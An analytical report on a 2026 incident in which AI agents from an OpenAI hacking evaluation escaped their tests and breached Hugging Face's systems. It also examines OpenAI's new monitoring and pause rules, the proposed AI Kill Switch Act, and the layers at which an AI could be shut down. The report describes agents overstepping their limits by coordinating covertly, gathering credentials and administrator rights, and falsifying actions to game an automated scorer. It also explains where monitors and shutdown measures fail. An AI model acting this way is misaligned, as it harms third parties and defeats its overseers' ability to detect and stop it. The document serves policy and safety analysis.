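In this incident, the first sign under the stopping-time condition was the alert of 27 June, and the serious harm was the breach of Hugging Face's production systems.

| Event | Date | Days after the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert; staff advise that a stop is not required | 27 June | 0 |
| OpenAI takes Artifactory offline | 5 July | 8 |
| Tests restart | 7 July | 10 |
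| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July | 11 |
| **Agents breach Hugging Face's production systems** | **11 July** | **14** |
| Hugging Face locks the agents out | 13 July | 16 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 19 |
| OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 19 July | 22 |
| **OpenAI finishes blocking the tests** | **20 July** | **23** |
| Staff report the model family shut down | 23 July | 26 |
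| OpenAI stops all training and use of the model | 25 July | 28 |
| OpenAI shuts down the last known version | 29 July | 32 |

The June alert came from an automatic tool, and responders seem to have traced it to ExploitGym the same day, so detection and attribution took almost no time. The decision took 22 days and execution about one:

0 + 0 + 22 + 1 = 23 days, against 14 days to serious harm.

OpenAI was nine days too late, whichever event is counted as the first sign. It took 55 days and had 46 if the count starts on 26 May, or took 12 days and had 3 if it starts with the agents' return to the internet on 8 July.

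The sum counts the whole period as one long failure to stop, although OpenAI did interrupt the tests for a couple of days in early July. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack by itself. If OpenAI had made the same repair and restarted two days later, the agents would probably have found another way out, as they did in July. A stop in June would have helped only if somebody had refused to restart the tests until OpenAI understood why its agents were organising themselves.

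OpenAI had hours to respond once the attack was under way. The next table starts at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, when the agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face worker.

| Time since the first command | What the agents had obtained |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 51 minutes | Cloud credentials from several workers |
| 4 hours 11 minutes | A key to the company's private network |
| About 8 hours | Administrator-level rights to view a cluster |
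| Under 13 hours | Administrative access across several clusters |

The 23 days between the June alert and the full block are more than 42 times as long as those 13 hours. OpenAI's best response, on 19 July, took 5 hours and 34 minutes from alert to first stop. If OpenAI had noticed the agents' first command immediately and reacted at that speed, it would have begun stopping them before they had access across the clusters, but after they had the cloud credentials and the key to the private network. Some production credentials had already leaked that morning, so the 13-hour limit is generous.

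### Where the time went

Detection worked in May and June but failed in July. After the agents returned to the internet on 8 July, no alert led OpenAI to them for eleven and a half days. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the monitoring never alerted the researchers running the evaluation. The intruder may also have been easy to miss, because an attack that leaves everything running gives defenders less to notice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

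Hugging Face detected the agents sooner, though its disclosure suggests that weekends were a weakness. Its improvements include a system that pages someone within minutes of a serious alert "any day of the week".

Attribution was difficult because each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had logs of the attack and found OpenAI's Artifactory address during its investigation. OpenAI had the agents and the files they had stored. If the companies had compared technical records when they spoke on 17 July, they might have found the link three days earlier, before the agents read OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI knew by then that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and it had been running tens of thousands of hacking agents that same weekend, so it could have checked its own logs without waiting for an accusation.

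The most serious failure was in deciding what to do. On 27 June people at OpenAI knew which test was responsible and that its agents were communicating and moving through the network, and they had the means to stop it. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the security response approved a restart without knowing about the message board that the June responders had found. Knight's unread emails are a close parallel, except that somebody at OpenAI had read the warning and understood part of it.

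The way OpenAI classified the problem may have contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later as a result of misaligned behaviour. Fixing the vulnerability usually resolves a security issue, but if the model keeps looking for vulnerabilities, each fix only delays it until it finds another.

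Execution was slow but was not the main cause of the delay. OpenAI took about a day to block one test, partly because responders also had to clean up. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. A stop has to include cleaning up what agents leave behind, because other agents can use it even after the first ones have stopped. On 19 July a different unreleased model found access keys from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator control of Artifactory.

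### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

OpenAI has since introduced two 30-minute limits. Automated monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, along with its actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research staff who are paged to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

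Under the new rule, OpenAI's on-call staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. The regulator's staff at Davis-Besse similarly wanted proof of danger before they would order a shutdown. Without the time limit, people who are unsure could go on investigating while the agents keep working, as Knight's engineers did while their router kept running.

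Whether the rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June depends on how OpenAI defines severe and false alerts. The half-hour limit to pause covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI is still writing its severity scale. Its list of behaviours that may require escalation includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which the June responders had seen. But the responders might have called the alert false because they thought the behaviour was harmless in a hacking test. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false alert as one where the behaviour did not happen. Staff who believed the behaviour was real but harmless would then need a more senior person's approval to let the run continue.

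A person still has to carry out the pause. OpenAI is building a system that would terminate an evaluation if nobody answers a page within "a short period of time", and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. The timeout would help on a Saturday night, when the most likely failure is that nobody answers, but it would not have helped in June, because the person who answered gave the wrong advice.

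OpenAI also plans to specify who can pause or terminate a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that these powers were unclear before. The power over restarts may matter most, given what happened on 7 July. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt every run of a given type across the company, which should make halts faster to carry out.

If everything works, the two limits allow up to an hour before a pause begins. If a monitor had caught the first command at 16:07 on 11 July, staff would have been notified by 16:37 and would have had to begin pausing the agents by 17:07. That would have left 51 minutes to complete the stop before the agents collected cloud credentials from several workers. In the actual incident, OpenAI did not finish blocking the test until the next day, so meeting the pause limit depends on the shutdown tools it is still building.

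False alarms could undermine the whole arrangement. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 10,000. Staff would get three false alarms a day. If they failed to clear just one each day within half an hour, they would pause harmless research daily. Managers would have a strong incentive to raise the threshold for a severe alert, and could do so without telling anyone outside the company.

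### Would the new monitoring have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents had been on the internet for three days before the breach, so a monitor could have missed nearly two days of activity and still met that standard. The agents were also open in their reasoning. When one found the others, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

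The incident is fairly encouraging about *monitorability*, meaning how well a developer can tell what a model is doing, and why, from its written reasoning and actions. The agents worked hard to disguise their records, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained actions an agent had falsified. But these falsifications were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer, and the investigators saw little interest among the agents in disguising their reasoning. A model that expected people to read its reasoning and stop it might behave differently.

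OpenAI tested its claim on an incident it had already studied. Its researchers used what they learned from the investigation to make their monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, as seems likely, the test may overstate how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar incidents. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not examined, and would report how many harmless runs the monitor also flagged. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate alongside its claim, which matters because a monitor that alerted staff to every run would also have caught the attack.

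OpenAI's claim about monitoring also depends on its new pause rule, because an extra day's warning in July would have prevented the breach only if the people on call had paused the tests. OpenAI's staff had two weeks' warning in June and did not use it. When OpenAI made the claim, it had not yet tested the pause rule in a comparable emergency.

Outsiders could not check much of this. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, but the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the company's safeguards, response or remedies. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. They relied on OpenAI for their data and could not run the research model because the company had cut off access to it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that it removed nothing important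 to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they noted.

The investigators acknowledged other limits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. They also wrote that some of their drafting decisions were affected by concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Their main counts are probably sound because they could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, but their account of what individual agents were trying to do is less certain.

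The largest gap is the reasoning of OpenAI's employees, which is needed to judge whether the new rules address the real cause. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of it. The on-call staff in June may have lacked authority, misunderstood the danger or worried about interrupting expensive research. Clearer rules about who can make decisions would fix the first problem, and better training would fix the second. The third would need support from the top of the company, where the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing OpenAI's own review.

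OpenAI's review has also kept finding more activity by its models. In late July the company described a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September the company had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity online and was still examining past runs.

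## The AI Kill Switch Act and government power to order a shutdown

In June and July 2026, no American official had clear legal power to make OpenAI stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act to create such a power. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the means to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

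Moran defended the bill in terms of stewardship, which he said "means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). This definition is much narrower than the OECD's but easier to write into law.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 30 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; if that doesn't happen, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A second attempt would have a well-placed sponsor, because House Democrats take the majority in January and have elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post.

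### California's SB 1047

California came close to adopting a shutdown law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to write down the conditions for doing so. The developer would still have decided whether to shut a model down, although the state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law.

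The shutdown duty was a problem for developers who publish their weights, because they cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener amended the bill so that a full shutdown covered only models and modified versions under the developer's control. The amendment did not satisfy the critics. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off.

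Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to keep an off switch.

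### Which companies and models the federal bill covers

The sponsors' draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), uses the same $100 million figure as SB 1047. An AI system is a "covered technology" if the computing power that went into developing it would cost more than that at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three tests:

1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
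2. It offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The second test leaves out companies that only publish weights for others to download. Lieu confirmed this in an interview (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), calling open-weight models "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they like. The bill avoids the main objection to SB 1047 by not covering the models that are hardest to switch off.

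It is unclear how the tests apply to new and unreleased models. On a narrow reading, each model must meet the sales tests itself. A model launched in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so its developer would have no duties for it until 2027, when customers may have moved to a newer model. On a broad reading, a company that qualifies through its older products has duties for every sufficiently expensive system it runs. The wording gives some support to both readings. The company must have earned its revenue from "such technology", which suggests a particular system. But it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could be any of its systems.

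The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could settle this. It would have to revise the definitions of covered entities and technologies within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year afterwards. It would consider what a system can do, how its developer releases it, and the burden on small businesses. This partly addresses Newsom's complaint about fixed thresholds. The draft doesn't give CISA the same power to revise the definition of an emergency.

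### What companies must be able to do

A covered company would need the technical means to stop *inference* (running a trained model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would write the detailed rules and would have to consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

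The bill deals mainly with two of the four things a stop needs, capability and authority. It provides some information through incident reports and relies on fines to make companies willing to obey. A company would not have to set triggers for a shutdown, name a person who can stop a system at night or practise stopping it unless CISA added these duties.

Under the compliance clause, a company has 30 days from discovering a technical defect to fix it before the resulting breach counts as a violation. That is a reasonable period for late paperwork but a long one for an emergency switch. Without drills, a company may also discover the defect only when it needs the switch.

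### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
2. A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
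4. A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, meaning adversarial testing in a controlled environment, or during "other structured testing".

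Only the second kind requires serious harm, so the government could act on early signs. But the fourth is so broad that it would probably include the warehouse agent that kept opening accounts with suppliers, if that agent ran on a covered model. It might also include a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. Companies would have to report every covered incident, so they would either send CISA large numbers of trivial reports or adopt a narrower definition of their own.

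Under the draft bill, the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, which is a stricter condition than its sponsors' descriptions suggest. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, describes a power over a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". But if testers discovered that a model could help someone attack the power grid, the Secretary would have no power to act until something went wrong outside a test.

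The Secretary would act through CISA's director and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The draft sets no standard of evidence, and its deadlines apply mostly to the company.

| Step | Time limit in the draft |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
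| Secretary consults and decides | None |
| Company carries out the order | None, though an order could set one |
| Company preserves weights and records, notifies users and confirms compliance | As soon as practicable |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary answers | 5 days; silence counts as refusal |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
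| Order ends | No provision |

An order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders it. CISA must check that the company has obeyed, and the Secretary must report to Congress. But the draft doesn't specify how an order ends or what a company has to show before restarting a system. OpenAI's restart on 7 July led directly to the Hugging Face break-in, so an emergency law should deal with restarts. The gap also harms companies, which wouldn't know what evidence would get an order lifted.

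Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the larger fine would be about 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $40 billion a year that violated the emergency provisions for a week would take in about $770 million in that time and risk a fine of at most $140 million. The department must also hold a hearing before it imposes a fine. In a real emergency involving a very large company, the department would probably rely on another clause that lets it ask the Attorney General to go to court.

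### Could an order reach an internal model in time?

In an invented example, a developer earns $2 billion a year from one model. It uses a newer model, which cost $300 million in computing to develop, only for its own research. One Monday a research agent changes its own permissions so it can reach the internet. Staff notice the same day but do not stop it. Fourteen days later it breaks into another company. The same number of days passed between OpenAI's June alert and the breach of Hugging Face.

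On the narrow reading of the bill, the Secretary could do nothing, because the developer does not offer the newer model to anyone or earn money from it. On the broad reading, the developer qualifies through its older model, and the agent's behaviour is a covered incident because the agent was doing ordinary work, not taking a test.

Even then, the order would come too late if the developer waited until the reporting deadline. Suppose officials need two days to consult and issue the order, and the company needs one day to carry it out, about as long as OpenAI took to block its tests.

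| Report reaches officials after | Order | Shutdown | Total | Within 14 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (AI Kill Switch Act) | 2 days | 1 day | 18 days | No |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 2 days | 1 day | 10 days | Yes |
| 1 day | 2 days | 1 day | 4 days | Yes |

The seven-day limit comes from another of Moran's bills, described in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That bill would send reports to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. The table assumes Commerce would also share the reports with Homeland Security immediately. A one-day limit would leave more time for argument and error. No reporting deadline would help once the break-in had begun, because the July agents needed only hours.

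The bill would apply even less well to the actual incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The draft excludes red-teaming and "other structured testing", and it does not define the latter. A government lawyer could argue that the red-teaming exclusion requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but ExploitGym still seems to fit the description of structured testing.

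The earlier warnings make a better case for the bill. OpenAI's agents first used a message board and reached the internet during training, and training is not obviously a test. If the staff who noticed this around 26 May had recognised it as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. An order could then have arrived in time, at least on the broad reading. But the staff might not have recognised it, and officials could hardly have found out on their own. Even after the attack, Hugging Face could not identify the model responsible.

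The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors cannot have written it in response. But they kept the exclusion for testing when they introduced the bill and announced that it would address the problem. An exclusion makes sense because tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, and companies might test less if they had to report everything they found. Congress could avoid discouraging tests with a narrower exclusion, limited to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

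### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The sponsors also cite a case in which the government got models shut down. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable, which Anthropic had released days earlier, was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

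The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it cut off everyone. A company that serves a model from its own computers can evidently withdraw it very quickly. Anthropic's task was easier than OpenAI's in July, because it only had to close its customers' access and did not have to find escaped agents or stray copies.

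The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who similarly said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

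Anthropic said that the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government had known about before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same weakness. A security researcher quoted in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* thought Amazon's team was only "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". If Anthropic was right about the other models, shutting down Fable gave the public little protection, because attackers could have used GPT-5.5 instead. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

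Commerce did not publish its letter or its legal reasoning at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely basis. The act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had not previously used one to cut off all foreign access to an AI model.

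It is doubtful that export law reaches that far. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case of a controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees. A second theory treats some of the model's outputs as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build a cyberattack tool. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replies that the letter did not mention outputs and required a licence for the models themselves. A third theory is that using a model from abroad counts as an export. American law has not traditionally treated hosted software that way, and the House passed a separate bill in January 2026 to change this.

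Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access that day or the next. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the shutdown angered Europeans, helped Chinese competitors and hurt people who used the models to protect computer systems. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Companies therefore had little reason to expect such an order.

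Lieu argues that the episode shows the need for the AI Kill Switch Act, because the government had to improvise with a trade law that offered no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His criticism of the trade law is fair, but the bill would probably not have applied to Fable 5. When users get around safeguards, the model does something its developer has forbidden, but it need not be pursuing a goal of its own or hiding from a monitor. Nobody reported deaths or large losses, either. The bill also would not limit the government's power under export law, so Commerce could send the same letter again.

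### Political abuse, dependent services and the evidence for an order

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, a Lawfare critique of kill-switch proposals, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers the first question most clearly, by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security. But the president can fire the Secretary at any time, and may have reasons other than safety to shut down a company's main product.

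Anthropic's experience makes this a realistic worry. After the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge found that the attempt to blacklist it was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls when Commerce imposed them. This doesn't prove that the controls were political, but the government had not published its reasons, so outsiders had no good way to rule it out. Days before the controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

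The sponsors respond that a written procedure is safer than an improvised one because, as Lieu writes, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The bill improves on the June letter by requiring consultation, a report to Congress and a proportionate order, and by allowing a court to review the order. But a hostile official could find a loss-of-control scenario in almost any widely used model, and a company might lose weeks of business before a court ruled. Congress could make abuse harder by requiring the Secretary to publish the reasons for each order, with secret details removed, and by making each order expire after a couple of weeks unless the Secretary renews it on new evidence.

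The opposite danger is that officials never use the power. The bill says only that the Secretary "may" give an order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued one shutdown order in 28 years, which suggests how reluctant officials can be even when they have clear authority. A short order that expires automatically would help here too, because officials would find a two-week pause easier to approve than an indefinite shutdown.

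Shutting down a widely used model also stops the services that other companies have built on it. Those companies can usually do little to prevent this. The commentator Alex Goryachev notes that a company using someone else's model has authority to shut down only its own integration. A hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent messages might have no warning, because the bill requires a company to notify its users only after it receives a shutdown order, and then only as far as practicable.

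Lieu replies that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The draft partly supports this. An order must be proportionate, which should rule out a complete shutdown when disabling one capability would be enough. But the draft only requires CISA to *consider* making companies have milder measures and backups ready. If CISA decided against this, the Secretary might have to choose in an emergency between leaving a system on and switching it off. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States also lacks a trusted, standard process for judging whether a model is dangerous. Without one, officials cannot easily tell which milder measure would be enough.

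A kill switch may also fail to stop the system it targets. The four capabilities in the bill concern systems that the company runs, and would not reach a program that an agent has left on someone else's server. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts other ways to cut off such programs by the layer of technology involved. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the bill to science-fiction scenarios, such as an AI that attacks the power grid after changing the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. The July incident was far less dramatic, but OpenAI's agents did obtain credentials for the company's security tool, which makes the part about passwords easier to believe. If anything, this is a reason to keep the switch separate from the systems that agents can reach. A badly protected switch would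 also attract attackers, because whoever controlled it could turn off every service that depended on the model.

The hardest problem is deciding how much evidence justifies an order. A high standard would repeat the problem at Davis-Besse, where officials wanted proof that only a shutdown could provide. With a low one, officials could close a product worldwide because of a contested report like Amazon's. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set "meaningful standards and a defined process". The standard could depend on how long the order lasts. Credible signs of danger would justify a 48-hour restriction, while a longer one would require independent tests or records from the company. This would give officials time to investigate without letting them keep a model off on suspicion alone.

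Lieu also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. This suggests broad support for that half of the bill, but it doesn't show that voters want a cabinet secretary to have the power to order a shutdown.

### Why the British government refused

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order data centres in the country to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency. ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on the proposal with Sobel, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel called the attack on Hugging Face a reminder of the threat that AI systems pose.

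Andy Burnham's government rejected the idea on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Its main reason was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or other countries developed similar ones, according to the BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The government had also declined to support Sobel's separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. But it was considering narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

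The government's reason is good when the danger comes from abroad. If an agent running in California attacks a British hospital, closing a data centre in Slough will not stop it. The European Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the market has much the same limit. But Sobel's amendment concerned computers in Britain, which British officials can reach, and an agent might rent computing power in Britain wherever its developer is based. A power to shut those computers down would still help in some emergencies, though fewer than its supporters suggest.

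In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a different reason for not passing an AI law, saying it could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Companies might well delay a release in a medium-sized market if they first had to meet costly conditions there. An emergency power over data centres would impose no such conditions, so the objection applies to it much less. Britain could also lose access without passing any law, as it did for 18 days in June, when an order from Washington cut off Fable 5 for all users, including those in Britain.

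## Cutting off software, networks and electricity

An order to stop an AI system works only if it reaches somebody who controls a program, network or power supply that the system needs. That person often doesn't work for the company that made the model. Powerful systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore building several layers of defence.

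### Who can switch off each layer

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sort kill switches by "intervention level", from the buildings and chips that a model needs up to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with the technical control to carry out a shutdown. The owner can act narrowly or broadly.

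The next table applies this idea to an invented case, a retailer's delivery agent that runs on another company's model in a rented data centre. The examples for networks and chips follow the CSET analysis.

| Layer | Who can act | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Retailer | Revoke one agent's passwords | Take the delivery service offline |
| Model | Developer | Suspend the retailer's account | Stop serving the model to everyone |
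| Cloud | Cloud provider | Stop one rented machine | Close the customer's whole account |
| Network | Internet provider | Block one address | Cut the links between many addresses |
| Chips | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole cluster |
| Building | Data centre operator or electricity utility | Cut power to one rack | Cut power to the site |

The right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block an account or an address without affecting other customers. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require companies that have never worked together to take several broad measures at once. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.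 Hugging Face couldn't answer the first question in July 2026 because it didn't know whose model had attacked it.

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. A typical system has a sensor, a logic unit and a valve. If the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, the logic unit closes the valve automatically. Engineers keep this equipment separate from the controls that run the plant, so that one fault can't disable both. They usually design the valve to close if it loses power. They also apply the stopping-time condition by comparing the system's response time with the "process safety time", the interval between a fault and the dangerous event.

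AI developers could copy the separation fairly directly by keeping the stop control's machines and credentials out of the model's reach. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. No instrument measures loss of control the way a gauge measures pressure, and closing a valve stops a reaction in one vessel, while an AI system may be running in several places.

### The Brown University ladder

In a paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues list the available measures in order of escalation. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

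| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
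| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Disconnect from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

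The paper's scenario involves a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. It excludes a civilisational emergency, in which officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, modifies it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased space in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

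The first three steps fail in turn. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the logs are false. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials because no complete list exists. The developer can't shut the model down because the licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the hardware. Keeping a model's weights closed can therefore leave its developer almost as powerless as publishing them would.

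The best remaining hope is the data centre operator at step 4, which can switch off the firm's racks and leave the other tenants running. But an operator that disconnects a paying customer because a stranger says it should could face a lawsuit, so it may want a court order first. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, with a power cut as a weak fallback.

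### Why officials can't quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. They identify five failure modes, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions would apply.

American electricity law was written on the assumption that people want the power to stay on. Utilities can generally disconnect customers who don't pay, after due notice, or whose equipment is electrically dangerous, but these grounds don't cover an AI company that pays its bills and has safe wiring. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), which reports on the Brown paper, adds that the rules were not written for computing sites that could endanger people thousands of miles away.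 A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere during the proceedings.

The federal government has used its emergency powers over electricity on data centres, but not to turn them off. During a winter storm in early 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised grid operators to tell data centres and other large users to start their backup generators (Luke and Harrison, 2026). This freed electricity for other customers while the computers kept running.

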